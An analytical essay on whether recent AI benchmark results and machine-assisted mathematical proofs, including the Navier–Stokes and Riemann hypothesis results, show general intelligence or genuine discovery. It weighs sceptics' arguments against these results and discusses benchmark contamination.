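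ARC Prize's Provider Adapter harness now does the same for any company whose model has such features. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 99.9% with this harness. Memory mattered more than time spent thinking. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to "none". It adds that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness.

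This kind of help differs from a harness that contains part of the solution. Shortly before the launch, researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 a harness designed by hand for one game. It scored 97.1% on that game and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* quotes Chollet's position that developers may not use harnesses made for the test, but may use general settings available to every customer if they report them. That rule seems sensible. The Standard score is better for comparing models, because they all play under the same conditions. The adapter score is more informative about whether a machine can find the rules of a new game, since people also remember their own thoughts while they play.

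With the adapter and its highest reasoning effort, Astra used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of the levels. It wrote down each game's rules in a compact notation of its own. In a separate test that let it write and run programs, it played a maze game with guards. It built separate programs to find its way, fight, predict where the guards would go, and check its predictions against what happened. The orbit network had no comparable step because it produced predictions without stating a law that it could test.

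The score leaves out some of what Chollet's definition counts. It measures experience within the game by counting moves, but Astra had also learned from an enormous amount of text beforehand and may have practised on similar games. The score also leaves out computing. The run that reached 99.9% cost $18,817, or about $340 a game, whereas people in the foundation's tests were paid about $13 for each game they tried. OpenAI estimates from the foundation's records that the average person tested would have scored 48% on the public games.

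### Contaminated and badly built tests

Landgrebe and Smith argue that rising test scores are poor evidence of general intelligence because the tests are unreliable. A test is contaminated if its questions or answers are in a model's training data. One study they cite hid a wrong option in multiple-choice questions and asked models to fill it in. Some commercial models could, which is hard to explain unless they had seen the questions before. Companies can also choose which scores to publish. On Chatbot Arena, where visitors vote for the better of two answers, some companies privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best version's result.

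Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of faults in real software on which companies had been reporting scores of about 80%. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it would stop using the benchmark. Its staff had examined 138 problems that a strong model often failed to solve, and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of at least 59.4% of them (about 82). Some tests rejected working solutions. Models from several companies could also reproduce some of the official solutions without looking them up.

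These two faults have opposite effects, since remembering a solution inflates a model's score and a test that rejects working code lowers it. OpenAI also chose the 138 problems from those its model kept failing, where faulty tests are most likely to turn up, so they were not a random sample. The audit is therefore a good reason to stop using the benchmark, but it does not show that the scores were too high overall. Landgrebe and Smith add that leading models scored only about 23% on SWE-bench Pro, a newer test with some unpublished code, but acknowledge that its problems are longer and harder.

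Hidden test sets deal with the simplest kind of contamination, because a model cannot memorise unpublished answers. They also reveal when a system works only on the published examples. One entrant in the ARC-AGI-3 contest told ARC Prize that results on the public games did not reliably predict results on the hidden ones. Hidden games could still leak when ARC Prize tests commercial models, since the games have to pass through the companies' computers. Contest entries must run offline, which removes that risk. Faisal reports that the 2026 winner, running offline, scored 91.25% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles.

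But a hidden test set does not prevent a company from training a model on thousands of similar puzzles. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. On Witness, a private collection of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor than it had on ARC-AGI-3. In one game with common mechanics, its output contained the hidden rules before it had made a move. It did worse than its predecessor in another game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks these results are consistent with training on games of the same type, although his test cannot show whether Anthropic did this.

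Such practice means that part of the score reflects experience with the genre, which Chollet hoped to exclude. The practice is legitimate, since a person who has played many video games also learns a new one faster. Landgrebe and Smith argue more generally that a fixed set of questions cannot show how a model will cope when circumstances change. ARC-AGI-3 partly meets this objection because every game has its own rules, and later levels combine them in new ways, but all the games come from one set of designers who follow one format.

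### Which sceptical predictions have failed

Some predictions have clearly failed. Before the launch, ARC Prize expected that even a machine that solved the games would need many more moves than people, but Astra needed only about half as many as people did.

Chollet told the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2024 that large language models were a dead end on the way to AGI. Afifi-Sabet, in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, repeats this and adds that no language model has come close on Chollet's benchmark, which is no longer true. Chollet's own view is harder to judge, because the models he had in mind were mostly trained to predict text, whereas Astra also reasons at length before it acts. His doubts about prediction alone may have been right, and the orbit study supports them. But systems built on language models can now learn new rules from a few examples.

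Landgrebe and Smith predict that tests with hidden and constantly renewed material will show that machines cannot cope with "token sequences that are absent from their training material". Astra coped with the ARC-AGI-3 games, which are hidden but not constantly renewed. This counts against the prediction, but not against their larger thesis that no machine will ever have general intelligence, because only an actual AGI could refute that.

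The results also don't resolve Deutsch's main doubt. In ARC-AGI-3 the player has to discover the goal, but the designers have already chosen it, and the game signals when a level is complete. A scientist has to decide which problem is worth working on and judge a theory before anyone can confirm it. ARC Prize says it is "not claiming that it is AGI", and that the games, unlike the real world, are closed and predictable. Faisal reports that the foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 early in 2027, with tasks that require the solver to come up with a new idea instead of applying a known one.

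## The record of machine discovery in mathematics and science

In research, unlike in the ARC-AGI-3 games, nobody knows the answer in advance, and solving a problem sometimes requires a new concept. In 2026 machines solved many problems that people had posed, but there is much less evidence that they can choose problems or create concepts.

### Mathematical problems with and without known answers

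Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, runs FrontierMath, a collection of hard mathematical problems whose authors know the answers. When Epoch launched Tier 4, the hardest level, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. Epoch later corrected errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, leaving 43 in Tier 4. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected set. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), the model then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. The corrections can explain only part of the rise. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to get right, a perfect solver would still have scored 58%.

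Open problems are a better test of discovery because a model cannot have memorised an answer that nobody has found. But companies usually decide which successes to announce. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes a fixed collection of open problems that supplies the missing "denominator", the number of problems attempted. In Epoch's official run, Astra solved two of the 68 problems.

In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős. He had asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart, and thought the number could grow only slightly faster than n. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reported ten more results in August. OpenAI said each had cost less than $2,000, but the programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted that the company did not say how many other problems it had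 spent that much on without success.

The main ideas behind at least one of Astra's results came from earlier papers. Scientific American reports that the key step combined ideas from a 2016 paper and a 2019 paper. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, called the result "creative and at the same time elementary". The magazine attributes such successes to superhuman patience in fitting pieces together, not to a profound intellectual leap. But human mathematicians also prove many theorems by combining other people's ideas, and nobody had combined the ideas in these two papers before.

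### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid moves. For a fluid that cannot be compressed, they are

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f,  ∇ · u = 0

Here u is the velocity at each point, p is the pressure divided by the density, ν is the viscosity and f is any outside force. The left side of the first equation is the acceleration of a small parcel of fluid, and the right side adds up the causes of that acceleration. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a solution to each of seven Millennium Prize Problems. One of them is to determine whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly always continues to do so, or the equations can break down.

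On 8 September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced that an internal system had proved that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down. Science News' *AI may have solved one of math's biggest puzzles, raising controversy* describes the system's solution as a vortex that becomes thinner and faster until its speed is infinite. The vortex needs an outside force, which some versions of the official problem allow. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that OpenAI claims to have proved two of these versions but does not intend to seek the prize.

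People chose the problems that OpenAI's agents worked on. In an account that Willison quotes, OpenAI says its researchers heard rumours on 1 September that someone had solved two Millennium problems, so they tried their new model on all the open ones and a few others. By the company's figures, the agents solved Navier–Stokes after 88 hours, having exchanged 2.7 million messages and written about 130 billion tokens on that problem. They wrote about 300 billion tokens across all the problems. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), executives said that roughly 10,000 agents took part and that the solution cost "millions of dollars".

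It is harder to say who supplied the ideas. The rumours concerned Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. On 15 August they had used language models to prove that the equations break down when ν is zero, a major step towards the full problem. 24tv.ua's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки* (2026) reports that the two accused OpenAI of accessing their data and using their ideas, which OpenAI denied. Even a rumour without any mathematics would have been useful, because it suggested the problem was worth spending millions of dollars on.

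Astra took another 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean, a programming language that lets software check every logical step, and to verify it. Mathematicians interviewed for NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believed the 166-page proof was correct but had learned little from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said it was "not written for humans", though he thought it could help the field after serious rewriting.

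On 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge announced a stronger result, that the equations can break down with no outside force. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reported that, as of 25 November, nobody outside the team had confirmed it and the pair had not released a numerical certificate on which the proof depends.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 mathematical problems. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company gave about 4,000 problems to an unreleased model and published the results it considered significant. If all these results are correct, the model made significant progress on about 9% of the problems. That is three times Astra's rate on Epoch's collection, but OpenAI chose the problems and decided which results were significant.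 It did not publish its prompts, so outsiders cannot tell how much help the model received. A group of independent mathematicians that OpenAI consulted did not endorse the findings.

The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two used. The company revised 14 more, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. Many of the proofs have Lean versions, but OpenAI acknowledges that some of the others may contain errors. Checking the proofs without Lean versions by hand will be slow. In an article relayed by 24tv.ua, Melissa Lee describes a senior colleague who tried to read a manuscript on a problem that had long interested him. He said that as a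 journal reviewer he would have rejected it immediately because it was so hard to understand.

One OpenAI manuscript claims that the Riemann zeta function, which mathematicians use to study prime numbers, is never zero at points whose real part exceeds 7/8. The Riemann hypothesis implies a much stronger statement, and a proof of the hypothesis appeared less than seven weeks later. The manuscript's conclusion is therefore very probably true, whether or not its argument is correct.

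### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Prime numbers become rarer as numbers grow, and mathematicians have a good formula, li(x), for estimating how many there are up to any number x. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann showed that the error in this kind of estimate depends on where the zeta function is zero. Some of its zeros are at −2, −4, −6 and so on. He conjectured that all the others have real part 1/2. If so, then for every x from 2,657 upwards

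|π(x) − li(x)| < √x · ln x / (8π)

where π(x) is the actual number of primes up to x. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, for example, so the formula allows an error of at most about 1.1 million. The true error is about 38,000. According to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*, computers had confirmed that trillions of zeros have real part 1/2, but there are infinitely many to check.

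On 20 November, Alpöge released a 17-million-line Lean proof that he had developed with Claude. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* reports that after he graduated in 2014, he told CNN Türk that he dreamed of solving the problem.

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length a letter in which Alpöge describes how he and Claude divided the work. His timeline runs from a result OpenAI announced on 6 October to the finished proof on 16 November. He took two ideas that worked in a simplified setting and guided Claude to a similar situation in the real problem. After that, he writes, Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

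The argument builds on Stepanov's proof of a simpler, related hypothesis. Stepanov's method limits the number of solutions to an equation by constructing a polynomial with a repeated zero at each solution. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counting repetitions, so if it is zero five times over at every solution, there can be at most 20 solutions. Derivatives reveal repeated zeros, but there is no obvious way to differentiate whole numbers. Alpöge and Claude looked for a substitute in theta lifts, which convert one highly symmetrical function into another. Each lift in a chain imitates one repetition of a zero. Claude suggested a chain of √X lifts for studying the primes up to X, or 1,000 lifts for the primes up to a million. Alpöge expected other mathematicians to find this astonishing.

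### How mathematicians checked the Riemann proof

A valid Lean proof can still prove the wrong thing if someone wrote the theorem's statement incorrectly in code. The statement of the Riemann hypothesis was already in Mathlib, a public library of mathematics in Lean, where experts had examined its wording. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. Dozens of people compiled his code, and several separately written checkers accepted the proof. Formal proofs show that two of these checkers cannot accept a false proof, provided ordinary set theory is sound.

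unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) adds that Andrew Sutherland of MIT checked all 175,187 modules and found that the main theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms. His checks also covered an extension of the hypothesis to a family of related functions. It is therefore very unlikely that the proof is wrong. The Clay Institute was nevertheless undecided about the prize in early December, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Its president said the rules came from "a pre-AI era".

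Few people expected this so soon. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that skilled forecasters had given a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, had recently suggested that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. Alessandro Maria Masullo, working without AI, has written a rival draft of more than 900 pages, but it is unfinished and mathematicians are still studying it.

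Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, calls the achievement amazing but says current AI could not have managed it alone. He argues that an AGI would not have needed a brilliant mathematician to guide it. Alpöge's letter supports Marcus on how much guidance Claude received. But it does not show that Claude would have failed without Alpöge, since nobody has reported a comparable attempt in which Claude worked alone.

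### Whether these proofs explain anything

For most of history, a mathematician could check a proof only by following its reasoning, so a proof that convinced experts usually gave them some idea of why the theorem was true. Lean can check a proof without anyone understanding it. Alpöge admits that he is not yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out, and that his summary of them "might make zero sense".

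Many mathematicians are unhappy about this. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* quotes Maksym Radziwiłł, who says the object of mathematics is the question "why?" and the proof does not answer it at all. According to The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*, Tao said mathematicians had "learned almost nothing mathematically" from the proof. The column also quotes William Thurston, who wrote in 1994 that mathematicians should measure their success by whether they help people think more clearly about mathematics.

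A proof that nobody understands can still contain an explanation, just as a book can contain one in a language that none of its owners can read. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has published a draft guide to the methods, and Alpöge expects others to shorten the argument greatly. (Reports that a version for human readers ran to 250,000 pages seem to come from a joke, for which IBTimes Australia says he apologised.) If mathematicians extract a short argument that shows why the zeros must lie where they do, the proof will have contained the explanation from the start, though it would still be hard to say whether Claude had understood it.

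### An enzyme system and two studies of machine learning

Empirical science has no equivalent of Lean. Reuters reported on 23 September that Anthropic said Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. According to the New York Times' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a research group in Copenhagen says it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude.

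If that account is right, people had chosen this subject and established part of the result before Claude contributed. Claude may still have added something, but to tell, outsiders would need to compare its work with the group's earlier findings and conversations. A laboratory test could confirm how the enzymes behave, but not who had the idea. Until someone makes that comparison, the enzyme system is weak evidence that Claude can make discoveries by itself.

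Machine learning may be easier for an AI agent than other sciences, because the agent can do the experiments on a computer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, performed similarly on one of the questions.

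People had again chosen the questions, but here the agents also had to decide which experiments would answer them and what the results meant, which took more than good code. Two cases are too few to establish a general failure, and the authors may have preferred their own approaches. Both models are older than Astra. Still, the contrast with mathematics fits Deutsch's argument that it is much easier to train a machine when a program can check for success.

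### Hassabis's Einstein test

To test whether a machine can create a new theory, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed checking whether a model could discover relativity with only the evidence Einstein had. Modern text explains relativity, so the experimenters would have to train the model only on texts that predate the theory.

Relativity is a good choice because it required a new concept as well as a calculation. Before Einstein published special relativity in 1905, Hendrik Lorentz had equations for how moving clocks and rulers would behave, but he assumed that there was one true time. Einstein concluded that there is no such time, and that two flashes of lightning that are simultaneous for someone on a railway platform are not simultaneous for a passenger on a moving train. A model that found only Lorentz's equations would have solved much of the mathematics without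 discovering relativity.

The result could be misleading in either direction. The model might succeed only because a later introduction to an old book mentioned Einstein, or because a question such as "could time depend on the observer?" gave away the main idea. A failure might only mean that the model had too little text to learn from, since far less survives from before 1905 than companies now use for training, and present methods learn inefficiently. A fair test would also have to let the model choose its own questions, because otherwise the experimenters would be pointing it towards the right problem with knowledge that Einstein did not have.

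Physicists in 1905 did not know that relativity is right, as the judges would. Lorentz's theory and Einstein's made the same predictions about the experiments that had failed to detect the Earth's motion through space, so physicists could not use those experiments to choose between them. Many came to prefer Einstein's because it derived everything from two general principles. Patel's interview with Michael Nielsen (2026) discusses the same pattern in the acceptance of Aristarchus's theory. A machine that did science by itself would also need to judge theories this way. A test of only whether it can produce a theory physicists already accept would not measure that ability.

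### How the record compares with what the sceptics expect

Deutsch would expect machines to do well at problems like the Riemann hypothesis, because Lean defines success as exactly as the rules of chess define checkmate. Claude's part in the proof fits his view less well. If Alpöge's account is accurate, Claude proposed steps that Alpöge had not thought of and could not fully follow. Those steps may have come from papers in Claude's training data, as the ideas behind Astra's result did. If not, Claude produced new conjectures that survived criticism, which is much of what Deutsch means by creating knowledge.

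Astra's combination of two older papers fits Gopnik's view of large models as cultural technologies. The Riemann proof fits less easily because it established something nobody knew, although it involved none of the experiments that Gopnik said would impress her. Tao said in March that a solution would require either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. If Claude found such a connection, it made a discovery, even if people had supplied everything it connected.

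Wolfram would have little reason to be surprised. A proof covers all the zeros at once, which a computer checking them one at a time could never do, so the proof is a shortcut like the pockets of reducibility he expects AI to find. The agents working on Navier–Stokes wrote 130 billion tokens, which gives no reason to think they avoided any necessary computation.

There is no good evidence yet that a machine can choose an important problem. People posed the Millennium problems, the 4,000 questions and the research questions that Kirgis and colleagues used, and the Copenhagen group says it was already studying the enzymes. The agents must have chosen many smaller problems along the way, but always in pursuit of a goal someone had given them. The lack of evidence may partly reflect what companies ask for, since famous problems make better announcements. Researchers could test for this ability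 by asking models and mathematicians to propose new problems, hiding who wrote each one, and seeing which prove fruitful.

The best candidate for a new concept is the chain of theta lifts. Alpöge supplied some of the ideas behind it, and Claude proposed its surprising length. OpenAI's own assessment is that its model's disproof of Erdős's conjecture has already inspired further work. If mathematicians begin using chains of theta lifts to prove other theorems, that will be good evidence that Claude helped create a concept. But if someone rewrites the theta-lift proof using only familiar methods, most of the credit for its ideas will belong to earlier mathematicians.
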